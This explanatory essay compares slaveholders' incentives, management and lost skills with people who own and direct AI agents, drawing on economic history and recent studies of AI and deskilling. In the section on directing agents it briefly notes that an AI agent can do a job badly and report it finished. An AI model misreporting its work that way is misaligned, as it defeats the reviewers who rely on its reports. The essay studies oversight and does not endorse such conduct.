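About 40 percent of white children in the South attended school in 1860, compared with more than 60 percent in the North. Southern states did not school enslaved children, whose literacy slaveholders saw as a threat. If a third of Southern children were enslaved, nearly three-quarters of all Southern children were out of school. Wright (2022) likewise writes in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy* that the South failed to educate most of its population.

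Bleakley and Rhode also give averages for the states on each side of the border:

| | Free states | Slave states |
|---|---|---|
| Schools per 36 square miles | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Teachers per 100 pupils | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Yearly budget per public-school pupil | $4.10 | $5.20 |
| Yearly budget per private-school pupil | $12.40 | $28.80 |
| State and local taxes as a share of all wealth, including slaves | 0.61% | 0.41% |
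| State and local taxes as a share of real estate | 0.84% | 0.77% |

Schools on the slave side of the border had more teachers and money per pupil. If the wider attendance gap also held near the border, the slave states may have spent as much per white child as the free states did, but with the money going to fewer pupils. Planters were willing to pay for tutors and private academies for their own children, but less willing to pay for other children's schooling. Taxes were similar as a share of real estate but much lower as a share of all wealth, so the slave states were not using their slave wealth to build a larger school system.

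Thin settlement also made schools harder to provide, since fewer families lived within walking distance of each one. Politics seems to have mattered too. Bleakley and Rhode cite work by Sun Go and Peter Lindert, who found that northern places with higher voting rates had higher school enrollment, but found no such pattern in the South.

The evidence on transport is weaker. In 1860 the eleven future Confederate states had about 9,000 of the country's 30,000 miles of railroad track, which roughly matched their share of the population. The claim in Conversable Economist that almost all of the new turnpikes, canals and railroads were in the North is therefore too strong for railroads. Its claim that Southern presidents vetoed seven bills to improve rivers and harbors between 1838 and 1860 is also slightly off, because Franklin Pierce of New Hampshire and James Buchanan of Pennsylvania issued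 some of the vetoes.

Southern railroads may still have done less for local development. The historian U. B. Phillips called Northern railroads "trade makers" and Southern ones "trade catchers" because the Southern lines mainly carried existing crops to port. But Francis points out that Virginia copied the Midwest's development policies in the 1850s and that railroad building in the South slowed after abolition. Abolition should have sped it up if slave property had been the main obstacle, although the war had also ruined many of the people who would have paid for new lines.

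### Owners of computing capacity

Wright's mechanism requires that owners can move their wealth and that its value doesn't depend on the prosperity of the people nearby. Data centers, which house the computers that run AI models, meet only the second condition. A company can't move a finished data center, but it can sell computing to customers anywhere in the world. Good local schools add little to the building's value. The owner does need electricity, cooling and fast network connections, so it has a reason to support the local power grid.

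A developer can move its model more easily than a planter could move his slaves, because the model can run in any suitable data center. But the developer needs customers who can pay and who know how to direct agents and check their work. Planters' customers were cotton mills in England and New England, whose ability to pay had little to do with schools in Georgia. Many AI customers live in the countries where developers operate, which gives developers some interest in those countries' schools. However, any one developer would receive only a small part of the gain from better schools, so it would probably rather have governments pay for them.

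Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The intelligence curse* that this interest in other people's skills could disappear with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most work of economic or military importance. States and firms have educated people, kept them healthy and given them some political influence partly because they needed their work. Drago and Laine expect those incentives to fade once AI does the work.

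They compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with oil or minerals to have slow growth and bad government. An oil state can get its revenue from wells that need few workers, so its rulers have less need for skilled, taxpaying citizens. The antebellum South may be a closer parallel, because planters, like owners of AI, got their wealth from labor and could sell their product abroad without educating their neighbors.

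The most common objection is that many resource-rich countries have done well. Norway was already a democracy with good schools when it found oil in 1969, and diamonds have helped Botswana grow quickly. Economists have found that resources do the most harm where institutions are weak. But most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry, so Norway never had to decide whether to invest in people whose work it no longer needed.

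Governments own the oil and minerals underground almost everywhere except the United States (Venables 2016, *Using Natural Resources for Development*), but private companies own most computing capacity, so governments have to tax it to get any of the income. The US government raises more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes. Much of that revenue would disappear if AI replaced a large share of paid work, so the government has a strong reason to care whether people have skills that still earn a wage. That reason would weaken if the government came to rely on taxes from AI companies instead.

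Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensions and medical care for people who no longer work, because retired people vote and most citizens think it is right. This suggests that public support for people can outlast their usefulness as workers, though pensions don't teach skills. AI could also make teaching much cheaper, and families and governments might then pay for more of it even if the financial return were smaller.

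The full curse requires AI to replace most human work, and that has not happened. Drago and Laine expect firms to start by no longer hiring junior staff, and there is some evidence of this. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported on payroll records from millions of US workers. Since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

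Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found that US firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment relative to other firms, mainly by hiring fewer people. But in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in occupations exposed to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom hit technology firms hard and may explain part of the American decline. All three studies use data from before AI agents could routinely do a day's skilled work, so they may understate the current effect.

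These studies measure jobs rather than training, but fewer junior jobs usually mean less training. Suppose a firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year and gets $50,000 worth of routine work, so training her costs a net $10,000. If agents can do the same work for $5,000, her work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, and the net cost of training her rises to $55,000. The firm may then prefer to hire experienced people whom other firms have trained. If every firm does this, experienced people will eventually become scarce.

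A modern firm that trains an employee can lose her to a competitor. Slavery offers no precedent for this problem, because a Roman who paid to train an enslaved physician could keep the income from his work. Hiring trainees becomes more worthwhile if AI agents help them do advanced work sooner. A trainee who produces $70,000 worth of work in her first year is worth hiring even if she later leaves.

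The analogy with slave property is weakest on taxes. A planter who disliked Virginia's taxes could take most of his wealth to Texas, but a company cannot move a data center that way. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world, taxes the computers inside them and uses the revenue to help pay for schools, whether or not the companies want better schools.

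Data-center owners have the most bargaining power before they build. Many US states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax to attract new projects. The chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, so owners can move elsewhere each time they replace them. Developers can also report some of their profits in countries with lower taxes. Loudoun County can still tax the computers already there, but a country that rents all its AI from abroad has no data centers to tax if its citizens' wages fall.

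## Whether owners lose the skill of managing

A planter who took his slaves to new land still needed someone who knew how to run a plantation, and many owners left that job to others. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a master only has to know how to order the work that a slave has to know how to do. He saw nothing grand in this knowledge, and noted that men who could afford a steward had him manage the slaves while they took up politics or philosophy.

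An owner who never manages anything may forget how, or never learn. This does him little harm as long as his steward manages well, but he needs some of the same knowledge to tell whether the steward does.

### The vilicus and the visiting owner

Rich Romans often owned several estates and spent much of the year in the city. On each estate a manager called the vilicus, usually a slave himself, assigned the work, looked after the stores and disciplined the other slaves. Cato (about 160 BC), Varro (37 BC) and Columella (about AD 60) explained in their farming manuals how owners should choose and supervise such managers.

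Cato describes the owner's visit as an audit. The owner walks around the farm on the day he arrives. The next morning he asks the vilicus what work the slaves have finished and compares the answer with the number of workers and days available. Cato expects the vilicus to make excuses about sick slaves, runaways or bad weather. The owner should reply with a list of jobs that slaves can do in the rain, such as cleaning wine jars, mending ropes and clearing out manure.

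This only works if the owner knows roughly how long each job takes. Cato assumed that he did, but Columella, writing more than two centuries later, was less sure. He complained that landowners handed their farms to their worst slaves, and that Rome had schools for cooking and hairdressing but none for agriculture. He also repeated a saying he credited to Cato, that things go badly for a master whose overseer (vilicus) has to teach him.

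Columella listed what a slave manager could get away with on a distant grain farm. He could hire out the oxen, plow carelessly, claim to have sown more seed than he had, and steal part of the harvest. Columella advised renting such farms to free tenants. An owner who could not supervise a slave manager could therefore rent out the farm instead of learning how to supervise him.

These complaints are weak evidence that Roman owners had become worse managers. Roman writers complained about decline constantly, and Columella had a farming manual to promote. Landlords who live elsewhere and hire free stewards have the same trouble, so the cause may be the owners' absence more than slavery.

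The manuals are clearer about what a supervisor needs to know. Cato wanted the vilicus to be able to do every job on the farm, and to do each one often without tiring himself, so that he would understand what the workers were thinking. Varro wanted workers to see that their foremen knew more than they did. On a well-run estate, then, the person who learned to supervise by doing the work was seldom the owner.

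### Shopkeepers and useful ignorance

In the towns, slaves also managed shops, workshops and ships. If an owner appointed a slave to run a shop, customers could sue the owner for the full value of contracts the slave made as part of the job. The owner could refuse responsibility by posting a notice where customers would see it, or limit it by having the slave trade with a peculium.

In one situation, Roman law even rewarded an owner for not knowing about his slave's business. Suppose the slave's trading stock is worth 1,000, and he owes 600 to his owner and 900 to his suppliers. An owner who didn't know about the trade could take his 600 first, which left 400 for the suppliers. An owner who knew had to share the loss in proportion to the debts, so he received 400, which was 200 less, and the suppliers received 600.

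An owner like this would have learned little about running a shop, but the arrangement was attractive because they didn't need to. People who buy shares in a company today make a similar choice, and few of them could run it.

### Overseers, drivers and absent planters

Large plantations in the antebellum South usually had a white overseer, and under him enslaved foremen called drivers, who kept the field hands working. Small slaveholders mostly managed for themselves and often worked in the fields too. The 1860 census counted about 38,000 overseers and 46,000 people who owned at least 20 slaves, so many planters must have managed their plantations themselves or relied on a relative or a slave to do it.

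*Slavery's Scientific Management*, Caitlin Rosenthal's chapter in *Slavery's Capitalism* (Beckert and Rockman 2016), gives examples of enslaved people who did managerial work. In 1842, the overseer on Eli Capell's Mississippi plantation was Tone, a slave who also picked cotton. Charles Thompson weighed each picker's cotton three times a day and remembered the totals until evening. His owner was depending on his ability to write and add, which Thompson hid because the law forbade educating slaves.

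### Were the planters good managers?

The Marxist historian Eugene Genovese argued in *The Political Economy of Slavery* (1965) that planters were not capitalists in the Northern sense. He thought they wanted money for a life of honor, leisure and command over other people. On his account, they spent their profits on more land and slaves, tolerated poor tools and careless work, and despised the cost-cutting habits of Northern businessmen.

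The planters' investments give him some support. Sutch cites work by Fred Bateman and Thomas Weiss, who found that manufacturing in the South earned two to three times the return of farming there, yet only 6 percent of planters took part. Bateman and Weiss blamed the planters' judgment. But another factory might have earned less than the average of the existing ones, and a planter who knew cotton might reasonably have doubted that he could run a mill.

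The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Time on the Cross* (1974). They calculated that Southern farms were 35 percent more efficient than Northern farms in 1859, and that Southern farms with slaves were 28 percent more efficient than Southern farms without them. They attributed the advantage to large plantations, with 16 slaves or more, where gangs worked at a steady and intense pace. Their measure compares the value of what a farm produced with what it used:

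efficiency = Q / (L^a × T^b × K^c)

Q is the value of the farm's crops and livestock at national prices, and L, T and K are its labor, land and capital. The exponents a, b and c are weights that add up to one. Dividing the South's result by the North's gives 1.35.

In *Reckoning with Slavery* (1976), Paul David, Herbert Gutman, Richard Sutch, Peter Temin and Gavin Wright attacked almost every part of this calculation. Sutch's later account of the dispute is therefore a participant's, but several of the objections are easy to follow:

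- Q measures revenue. Cotton yields were unusually high in 1859 while the price held up, so any farm that grew cotton looked efficient that year.
- Fogel and Engerman counted an enslaved woman's work as a fraction of a man's, and Wright thinks the fraction was far too low. If labor has a weight of 0.6 and the count misses a fifth of it, the index comes out 14 percent too high.
- They measured land by its price. Northern land cost more partly because it was near railroads, which made Northern farms look wasteful.

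When Wright compared farms that grew the same mix of crops, the advantage of slave farms disappeared, and large plantations did no better than small ones. There is also little evidence that planters commonly used gangs the way Fogel and Engerman described. Later studies used other statistical methods and reached conflicting results.

Even a perfect index would not show that planters managed well, because a mediocre manager with good cotton land in 1859 could easily have scored higher than an excellent one who grew wheat in Ohio. Fogel and Engerman first suggested superior management as an explanation in 1971. Fogel eventually conceded that their calculations did not establish it, but the critics did not show that planters managed badly either.

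### What the account books show

Account books are better evidence, because they record what individual planters paid attention to. On October 10, 1842, Capell wrote down how much cotton each of his fifteen slaves had picked. The total was 2,545 pounds, about 170 pounds each, which he noted was the most anyone had picked there in a day. He later expanded his workforce to eighty and bought a printed account book designed by Thomas Affleck, a Mississippi planter who had been a bank bookkeeper in Scotland.

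The cotton edition of Affleck's book contained fifteen forms. One recorded each person's picking every day, and another listed the plantation's slaves at the start and end of the year. On the final balance sheet, the planter charged 6 percent interest on the value of the land, slaves, tools and animals. A planter with $50,000 in such property had to make $3,000 before he could count anything as profit. Planters also rated workers against a "prime hand", a strong adult. Eight full hands, four half hands and four quarter hands counted as eleven full hands.

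As Rosenthal points out, Northern account books from the same period usually recorded wages, or what a farm produced and sold, but not how much each worker did. The more detailed records kept by planters like Capell are hard to reconcile with Genovese's description of planters, but men like Capell were a minority. Affleck claimed to sell 2,000 account books a year, and even by his most optimistic figures, no more than a quarter of the cotton planters with over thirty slaves would have had one. Most buyers filled in only some of the forms.

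The books also helped absent planters keep track of their overseers, and Affleck advertised them for this purpose. The overseer weighed each bale on the plantation, the owner recorded the weights again at the sale, and the totals were supposed to match. An owner could check this without knowing how to grow cotton, as long as his overseer could keep the records. The South Carolina planter James Henry Hammond complained that he had no hope of finding an overseer who could keep them.

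### Skill that depended on force

Rosenthal argues that planters could keep such precise records because they had so much control. Northern employers had to spend time attracting and keeping workers, who could quit. Capell's enslaved workers could not, so he could compare the same person's output from week to week and assign people to whatever task he liked.

Some of the planters' methods would have failed with workers who were free to leave. Henry Bibb, who escaped from slavery, described overseers who offered small prizes for picking the most cotton. They weighed what each person picked during the contest, and afterward whipped anyone who picked less than they had in the contest. Free workers could have found another employer, or at least refused to enter the next contest.

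Even sensible farm planning could depend on owning the workers. Southern corn yields were about 12.5 bushels an acre, compared with 32.4 in the West. Sutch explains that planters scheduled corn around cotton, and in August, when neither crop needed much attention, they had slaves strip the leaves from the corn for cattle feed. This cut the grain harvest by 10 to 18 percent. Stripping the leaves was still a reasonable use of labor for an owner who had to feed his slaves all year, but an employer who could stop paying workers in August would have had much less reason to do it.

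After the Civil War, many planters tried to keep using overseers and work gangs, now under yearly wage contracts. Freed people disliked working in gangs and being watched all day, and over the next fifteen years or so sharecropping replaced much of the gang work. Each family worked its own plot and gave the landowner part of the crop, so he had less day-to-day labor to direct.

The anti-enticement laws suggest that landowners found it hard to keep workers by other means, but a good manager might also welcome a law that kept wages down. The planters' knowledge of seed, credit and bookkeeping was still useful after 1865, but their methods for making people work faster were much less useful once the workers could leave. Slavery therefore seems to have trained some owners intensively in a narrow kind of management.

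### Directing AI agents

An AI agent can do a job badly and report that it has finished, and its user has to notice. People who direct agents won't come to rely on force, as slave owners did, and agents have no use for the grain that Columella said slaves stole.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied how more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing used generative AI, and found that employees moved from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service workers, for example, now monitor a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare these employees to machinists, who once ran mills by hand and now oversee computer-controlled ones.

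Interviews from 2023 to 2025 gave no consistent evidence on whether AI tools raised or lowered the skill that jobs required. Supervising machines can be demanding, as it is in a nuclear plant, or tedious. The interviews were mostly about tools that helped with a particular task, so they provide little evidence about agents that work alone for a day.

Many of the companies in the study began by building their own AI tools. One staffing firm built a program to write job descriptions because it wanted the experience, even though it expected that it could soon buy a cheaper one. Later, most companies preferred to buy tools and felt less pressure to develop their own expertise. Buying saves money, but a firm that has never built such a tool may find it harder to judge what a vendor is selling.

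Leading agents may still use some of the same abilities as leading people. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six human teams and six teams of AI agents through a series of puzzles. Each team had a leader and three followers, and some clues were known to only one member. The leader had to question the followers and then estimate how likely each answer was. Half the leaders started with people and half with agents.

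Leaders who did well with people usually did well with AI agents too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement noise. The corrected figure was still 0.69 after Weidmann and colleagues allowed for differences in leaders' puzzle-solving, general reasoning and typing speed. With both kinds of team, good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth. A cheerful tone went with better results only when the followers were human.

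An owner who ruled by fear would have struggled to use the skill of asking good questions, because people who expect punishment volunteer little. But the puzzles left out much of what managers do, including hiring, settling quarrels and keeping people motivated for years. The experiment also doesn't show that practice with agents makes anyone better at leading people, who, unlike agents, may threaten to resign.

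### When the agent also plans

Agents can now do some of the planning, so the people directing them may get less practice at it than if agents only carried out instructions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated the design of AI experiments from the programming. Either an AI model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The eight tasks included choosing data for training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

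Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and models were compared with the best attempt. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. A model that matched the expert's score in 20 hours instead of 40 would count as twice as efficient.

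Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate it would match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results had improved much more slowly.

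The experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation. The best of them measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for submissions with a component new to the literature. They found none among the 540 submissions from the models or among those from the experts.

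Somebody else had chosen the problems, and the researcher could see a score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of experts who could see the score. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

Deciding which research is worth doing seems harder to delegate. For a benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals. Other researchers agreed with their choices about 77 percent of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. For now, a laboratory director still has good reason to choose the problems herself. But she could leave most of the experimental planning to agents, which would put her in much the same position as Cato's landowner, who visits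 occasionally and asks what has been done.

### Checking work you no longer do

Cato's landowner could question his overseer, the vilicus, because he knew how long farm work took. People who review an agent's work need similar knowledge, and most of today's reviewers got it by doing the work themselves. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. One security engineer called one of Claude's proposals, which contained the kind of mistake that only an experienced person would catch, "really smart in the dangerous way".

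Using Claude safely requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision." The survey was not anonymous, and employees with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. It also dates from August 2025, when the models were much weaker, so the same engineers could probably delegate more today. Some already said that the limit of what they could delegate kept moving. In the six months before the survey, design and planning had grown from 1 percent to 10 percent of the staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

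Better agents make fewer mistakes, which may or may not make up for worse reviewers. Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong and an experienced reviewer catches nine out of ten of the errors. One task in a hundred then goes out with an undetected error. If a later agent gets only 2 percent wrong, but the reviewer is out of practice and catches only half of the errors, the rate is still one in a hundred. If the reviewer had kept her skills, it would have been one in five hundred.

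Cato's remedy was to have the supervisor keep doing the work, and a few Anthropic engineers do this by solving some problems without Claude. A firm could require this practice, but work would be slower, and a manager with a deadline would be tempted to skip it.

Another remedy is to use checks that need less expertise, as Affleck did with his two sets of bale weights. A firm can run a program's tests, or compare an agent's sales forecast with what customers later bought. This works best when the result is easy to measure. By comparing bale weights, an owner could detect theft, but not that the overseer was wearing out the soil. An insurer can count how many claims its agents settle in a day and still miss that they are turning down valid ones.

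In a shorter summary of their study, Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers plant occasional errors to see whether employees notice them. In *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, Murray compares such checks to random extra screening at airports, which helps keep staff alert. A firm could have an agent plant the errors. But a reviewer will sometimes flag something that nobody planted, and somebody at the firm has to know enough to tell whether she is right.

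## Whether owners lose practical skills

People who always have someone to do a job for them may forget how to do it, or never learn. Roman writers mocked rich slaveholders for this. A reviewer who never learned the work usually can't recognize an AI agent's mistakes.

Sententiae Antiquae's *Buying Erudition* (2023) reprints a letter in which the philosopher Seneca describes Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man who kept forgetting names as familiar as Ulysses, Achilles and Priam. Sabinus wanted to seem educated, so he bought one slave who knew Homer, another who knew Hesiod, and one for each of nine lyric poets. When he couldn't find suitable slaves, he had some trained. At dinner he kept them at his feet to give him lines to quote to his guests, but he often got stuck in the middle of a word.

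Sabinus said each slave had cost him 100,000 sesterces, about fifty times what an ordinary slave might cost. A flatterer named Satellius replied that he could have bought as many bookcases for less. Sabinus still believed he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. Satellius then suggested he take up wrestling. When Sabinus protested that he was barely alive, Satellius pointed out how many strong slaves he had.

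Pliny the Elder complained that Romans walked with other people's feet, recognized people with other people's eyes and greeted them with other people's memory. He meant the slaves who carried their owners in litters and told them the names of people they met. Pliny relied on slaves himself. According to a footnote in Pliny the Elder's *Natural History (Selections)* (2016), a slave took notes when Pliny had a book read aloud at meals. This help probably made him better informed, since he went on to write a 37-book encyclopedia.

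Both passages are moral satire, and neither writer compared slaveholders with people who didn't own slaves. Seneca wanted to show that nobody can buy wisdom, and Pliny often complained about declining morals. In Seneca's story, Sabinus already had a bad memory and bought the slaves to make up for it. Many Romans learned Greek from enslaved tutors, and Sabinus could have asked the slave who knew Homer to teach him some.

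### Forgetting, never learning and giving up

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice, as when an accountant who used to balance the books by hand no longer can. A younger colleague who has only seen software do it never acquired the skill. Neither can use a slide rule, but that doesn't matter, because accountants replaced slide rules with something better.

People who have forgotten a skill usually relearn it faster than a beginner learns it, and they know what they are missing, while someone who never learned it may not realize there was anything to learn. Researchers can detect a lost skill by testing the same people before and after they get help, but to find out what people failed to learn, they have to compare those people with similar people who learned without help.

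### When the household workers left

By late May 1865, only two of Gertrude Thomas's old house servants remained at her home in Georgia. In *Excerpts from the Journal of Gertrude Thomas*, she writes that she helped wipe the breakfast dishes, which she could not remember doing "more than once or twice in my life". She had little practice because she had never needed to do it, but it can't have taken her long to learn.

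*A Makeshift Kind of Life* (Glymph, 2008) follows Thomas and other former mistresses into the 1880s. Some clearly found housework hard. Delphine Taveau complained to her brother that she had to be cook, washer and chambermaid at once. Thomas was surprised by how quickly one chore followed another, and began to think of dessert as more dishes to wash. Laundry took skill, because starched clothes burned easily under the iron and the finest pieces needed several extra steps. Esther Palmer sent the clothes she wanted starched to a specialist and had a servant wash the rest at home.

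But these women mostly complained about drudgery, lost status and the difficulty of keeping servants. Few of Glymph's examples describe a woman who tried a task and could not do it. Tryphena Fox, a Northerner who had married into the South, did her own housework for weeks in 1868 while she waited for a favorite servant to return. She preferred this to training a new servant, so she must have known the work well enough to teach it. She may have learned it before she moved south.

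Janie Palmer took in washing and sewing for money. In 1883 she accepted an order for a dress "with fear and trembling", finished it in under three days and earned $1.50. She could evidently do laundry, but she wanted somebody else to do hers badly enough that she was then paying $5 a month for it. At the rate she earned on the dress, that was almost ten days of sewing.

Mistresses had also learned something from giving orders. A housekeeping guide excerpted on the history site NC Anchor advised the mistress to go into the kitchen after breakfast, plan dinner and measure out the butter, sugar and flour for the cook. A woman who did this every day would know what went into a dish, even if she had never cooked it. In 1866, women from some of Charleston's richest planter families founded a society to sell their own needlework, jellies and pickles. Glymph points out that before the war, a mistress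 who wrote that she had made jam had usually supervised the slaves who made it.

Other skills were new to them. Most mistresses had been able to ignore household accounts but now had to keep them. Grace Elmore found it "disgusting" to have to calculate so closely.

White families also bought machines. A former slaveholder observed in 1877 that stoves and sewing machines had become much more common because white people who did their own work were "clamorous for conveniences in which they would not indulge their slaves". William Reynolds, who sold stoves in Alabama for his uncle in New York, expected to make $900 to $1,000 on a shipment that cost $1,300. John Hicks's theory of induced innovation predicts this when labor becomes expensive, although here the machines saved the buyers' own labor.

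According to a review on History Cooperative, Glymph drew on diaries, family papers, court records and interviews with former slaves. These sources are good evidence of how people felt about housework, but they seldom show how long former mistresses took to learn to cook or how well they cooked. They do suggest that many of these women learned ordinary household skills only when they had to.

### Slaveholders' sons

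Benjamin Franklin thought that slaveholders' children grew up unfit to earn a living. If he was right, they should have done badly after 1865, when their families could no longer live off slaves. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) uses census records to compare how wealth changed in white Southern families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves.

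In an earlier working paper with the same title, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) describe their method. They matched about 200,000 household heads to the 1870 census, 350,000 sons to the 1900 census and 130,000 grandsons to the 1940 census. Most of the families were hard to find in the 1860 list of slaveholders, so they compared surnames, counting a name as a slaveholder surname if families with that name owned more slaves than was typical in their county. They also ran a second comparison with people they could identify as slaveholders.

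Among men at the 95th percentile of national wealth before the Civil War, those with slaveholder surnames had about 15 percent less wealth in 1870 than those with other surnames. Ager and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of the first group had owned slaves, compared with 40 percent of the second. Because the groups differed by only 40 percentage points in slaveholding, the gap implies a loss of about 38 percent for a definite slaveholder (15 divided by 0.4). Boustan put the extra loss at about 20 percent for slaveholders in general and 50 to 70 percent for the largest slaveholders in an interview for the American Economic Association's *The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War* (2021).

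The sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. If the sons had depended only on inheritance, about half of their fathers' loss should have carried over, leaving a gap of at least 5 to 8 percent in 1900. Most of the working paper's estimates for sons show no gap.

Ager and colleagues think family connections are the most likely explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry other slaveholders' daughters, often from families that had lost less than their own. Relatives could also lend money or offer a job. More than 60 percent of mill owners in North Carolina's growing textile industry came from prominent planter or farming families. Edward Copelan of Greene County, Georgia, whose family had lost its slaves and much of its wealth, left farming to work as a clerk and later did very well as a merchant.

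A less likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the sons inherited a talent for business or for managing workers. Sons also recovered in cities, where the comparison families often owned shops or factories and presumably had just as much business sense. Sons of small slaveholders and sons in counties that grew little cotton recovered too, though skill at managing a plantation workforce would have been less useful to them.

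Sons who were older than seven in 1860 recovered as well as younger ones, although they had spent more of their childhood with slaves to do the work. This is evidence against Franklin's claim that such a childhood makes boys unfit for work, because the older sons should then have done worse.

However, this tests skill only indirectly. The 1900 census did not ask about wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated each son's wealth from his occupation and where he lived. An incompetent farmer and an excellent one in the same county would look equally rich. The comparison families had also been rich before the war, and some had owned a few slaves, so their sons may have been just as unused to work. And the slaveholders' sons caught up only with other Southerners, when the South was far behind the North.

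Slaveholding families may therefore have struggled with housework while their sons still prospered. Glymph's letters are mostly about women's work at home, while Ager and colleagues measured men's occupations. An adult can learn most of the skills that these families lacked in 1865 within weeks or months, or pay someone else to use them. Copelan could be a merchant without knowing how to pick cotton or wash shirts, but he needed someone to give him a job in which he could learn the trade, and a well-connected family could help with that.

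### Better practice, worse exams

Slaveholders' practical skills were rarely tested without their slaves' help, but researchers can test people's skills after taking AI away. In a randomized experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 high school students practiced mathematics as usual, with a plain chatbot that could supply the answers, or with a guided tutor designed to make them work through each problem. All of them later took an exam without AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports the results, shown here relative to the students who practiced as usual.

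| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Guided tutor | 127 percent higher | no significant difference |

If students who practiced as usual had averaged 40 points out of 100 in both the practice and the exam, those with the chatbot would have averaged 59 in the practice and 33 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the chatbot was working very well.

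The chatbot users had learned less, presumably because many of them copied answers instead of attempting the problems, but they had not forgotten any mathematics. Students who used the guided tutor avoided this shortfall, but they did not clearly outperform those who practiced as usual, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. Most of that improvement apparently came from the tutor's help and disappeared when the help was removed. The experiment covered only certain topics and used AI that is now well out of date. A current tutor might teach better, though a current chatbot would also be better at supplying answers.

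*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a smaller trial that Anthropic ran with adults. Fifty-two software engineers had to complete a basic task using a programming library. All of them could search the web and read the instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterward, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is much of the work of supervising a coding agent.

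The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. The trial also covered only one session, so it did not test whether an engineer who used the same library every day for a year would eventually pick up the missing knowledge or keep asking the assistant.

Customer support agents who had used an AI assistant kept some of their productivity gains when it went down. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a firm that introduced the assistant, which suggested replies during live conversations. With it, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. Less experienced agents also began to communicate more like the firm's best performers.

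Students with a chatbot and new employees with suggested replies both got answers from a machine, but only the employees seem to have learned from them. The evidence on the employees is limited, because the outages were not a randomized test and handling customers at one firm is a narrow skill.

### Skills that people already had

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from Poland, where doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies began using an AI system that highlights possible adenomas, growths in the intestine that can become cancerous. The system was available only on some days. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it.

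Those 60 patients are a good reason for concern, but the doctors may have become less attentive rather than forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. They had years of experience, they still did some colonoscopies without AI, and only three months had passed. They may have become used to a machine pointing things out. Lenharo reports that the researchers suggest such tools can make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work alone. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also explain some of the drop.

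If attention is the problem, a hospital may be able to fix it fairly quickly, for example by telling doctors their detection rates from days without AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed and no remedy is established yet.

A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found clearer evidence of forgetting in a group of accountants. They had used automated accounting software that didn't involve AI for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The doctors still did part of their work unaided, but the accountants had gone years without practicing. The study covered only one group at one workplace, but it suggests that even trained professionals forget routine work if a machine does it for long enough.

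### Who does the thinking

Tsipursky suggests that the effect on skills depends on what people do with a machine's advice. A support agent reads a suggested reply, decides whether to use it, sees how the customer reacts and then handles the next conversation. A student who copies a solution skips the effort the exercise was meant to require. This explanation is plausible, and the difference between the plain chatbot and the guided tutor supports it. But the studies differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by varying only whether the person or the machine does the thinking.

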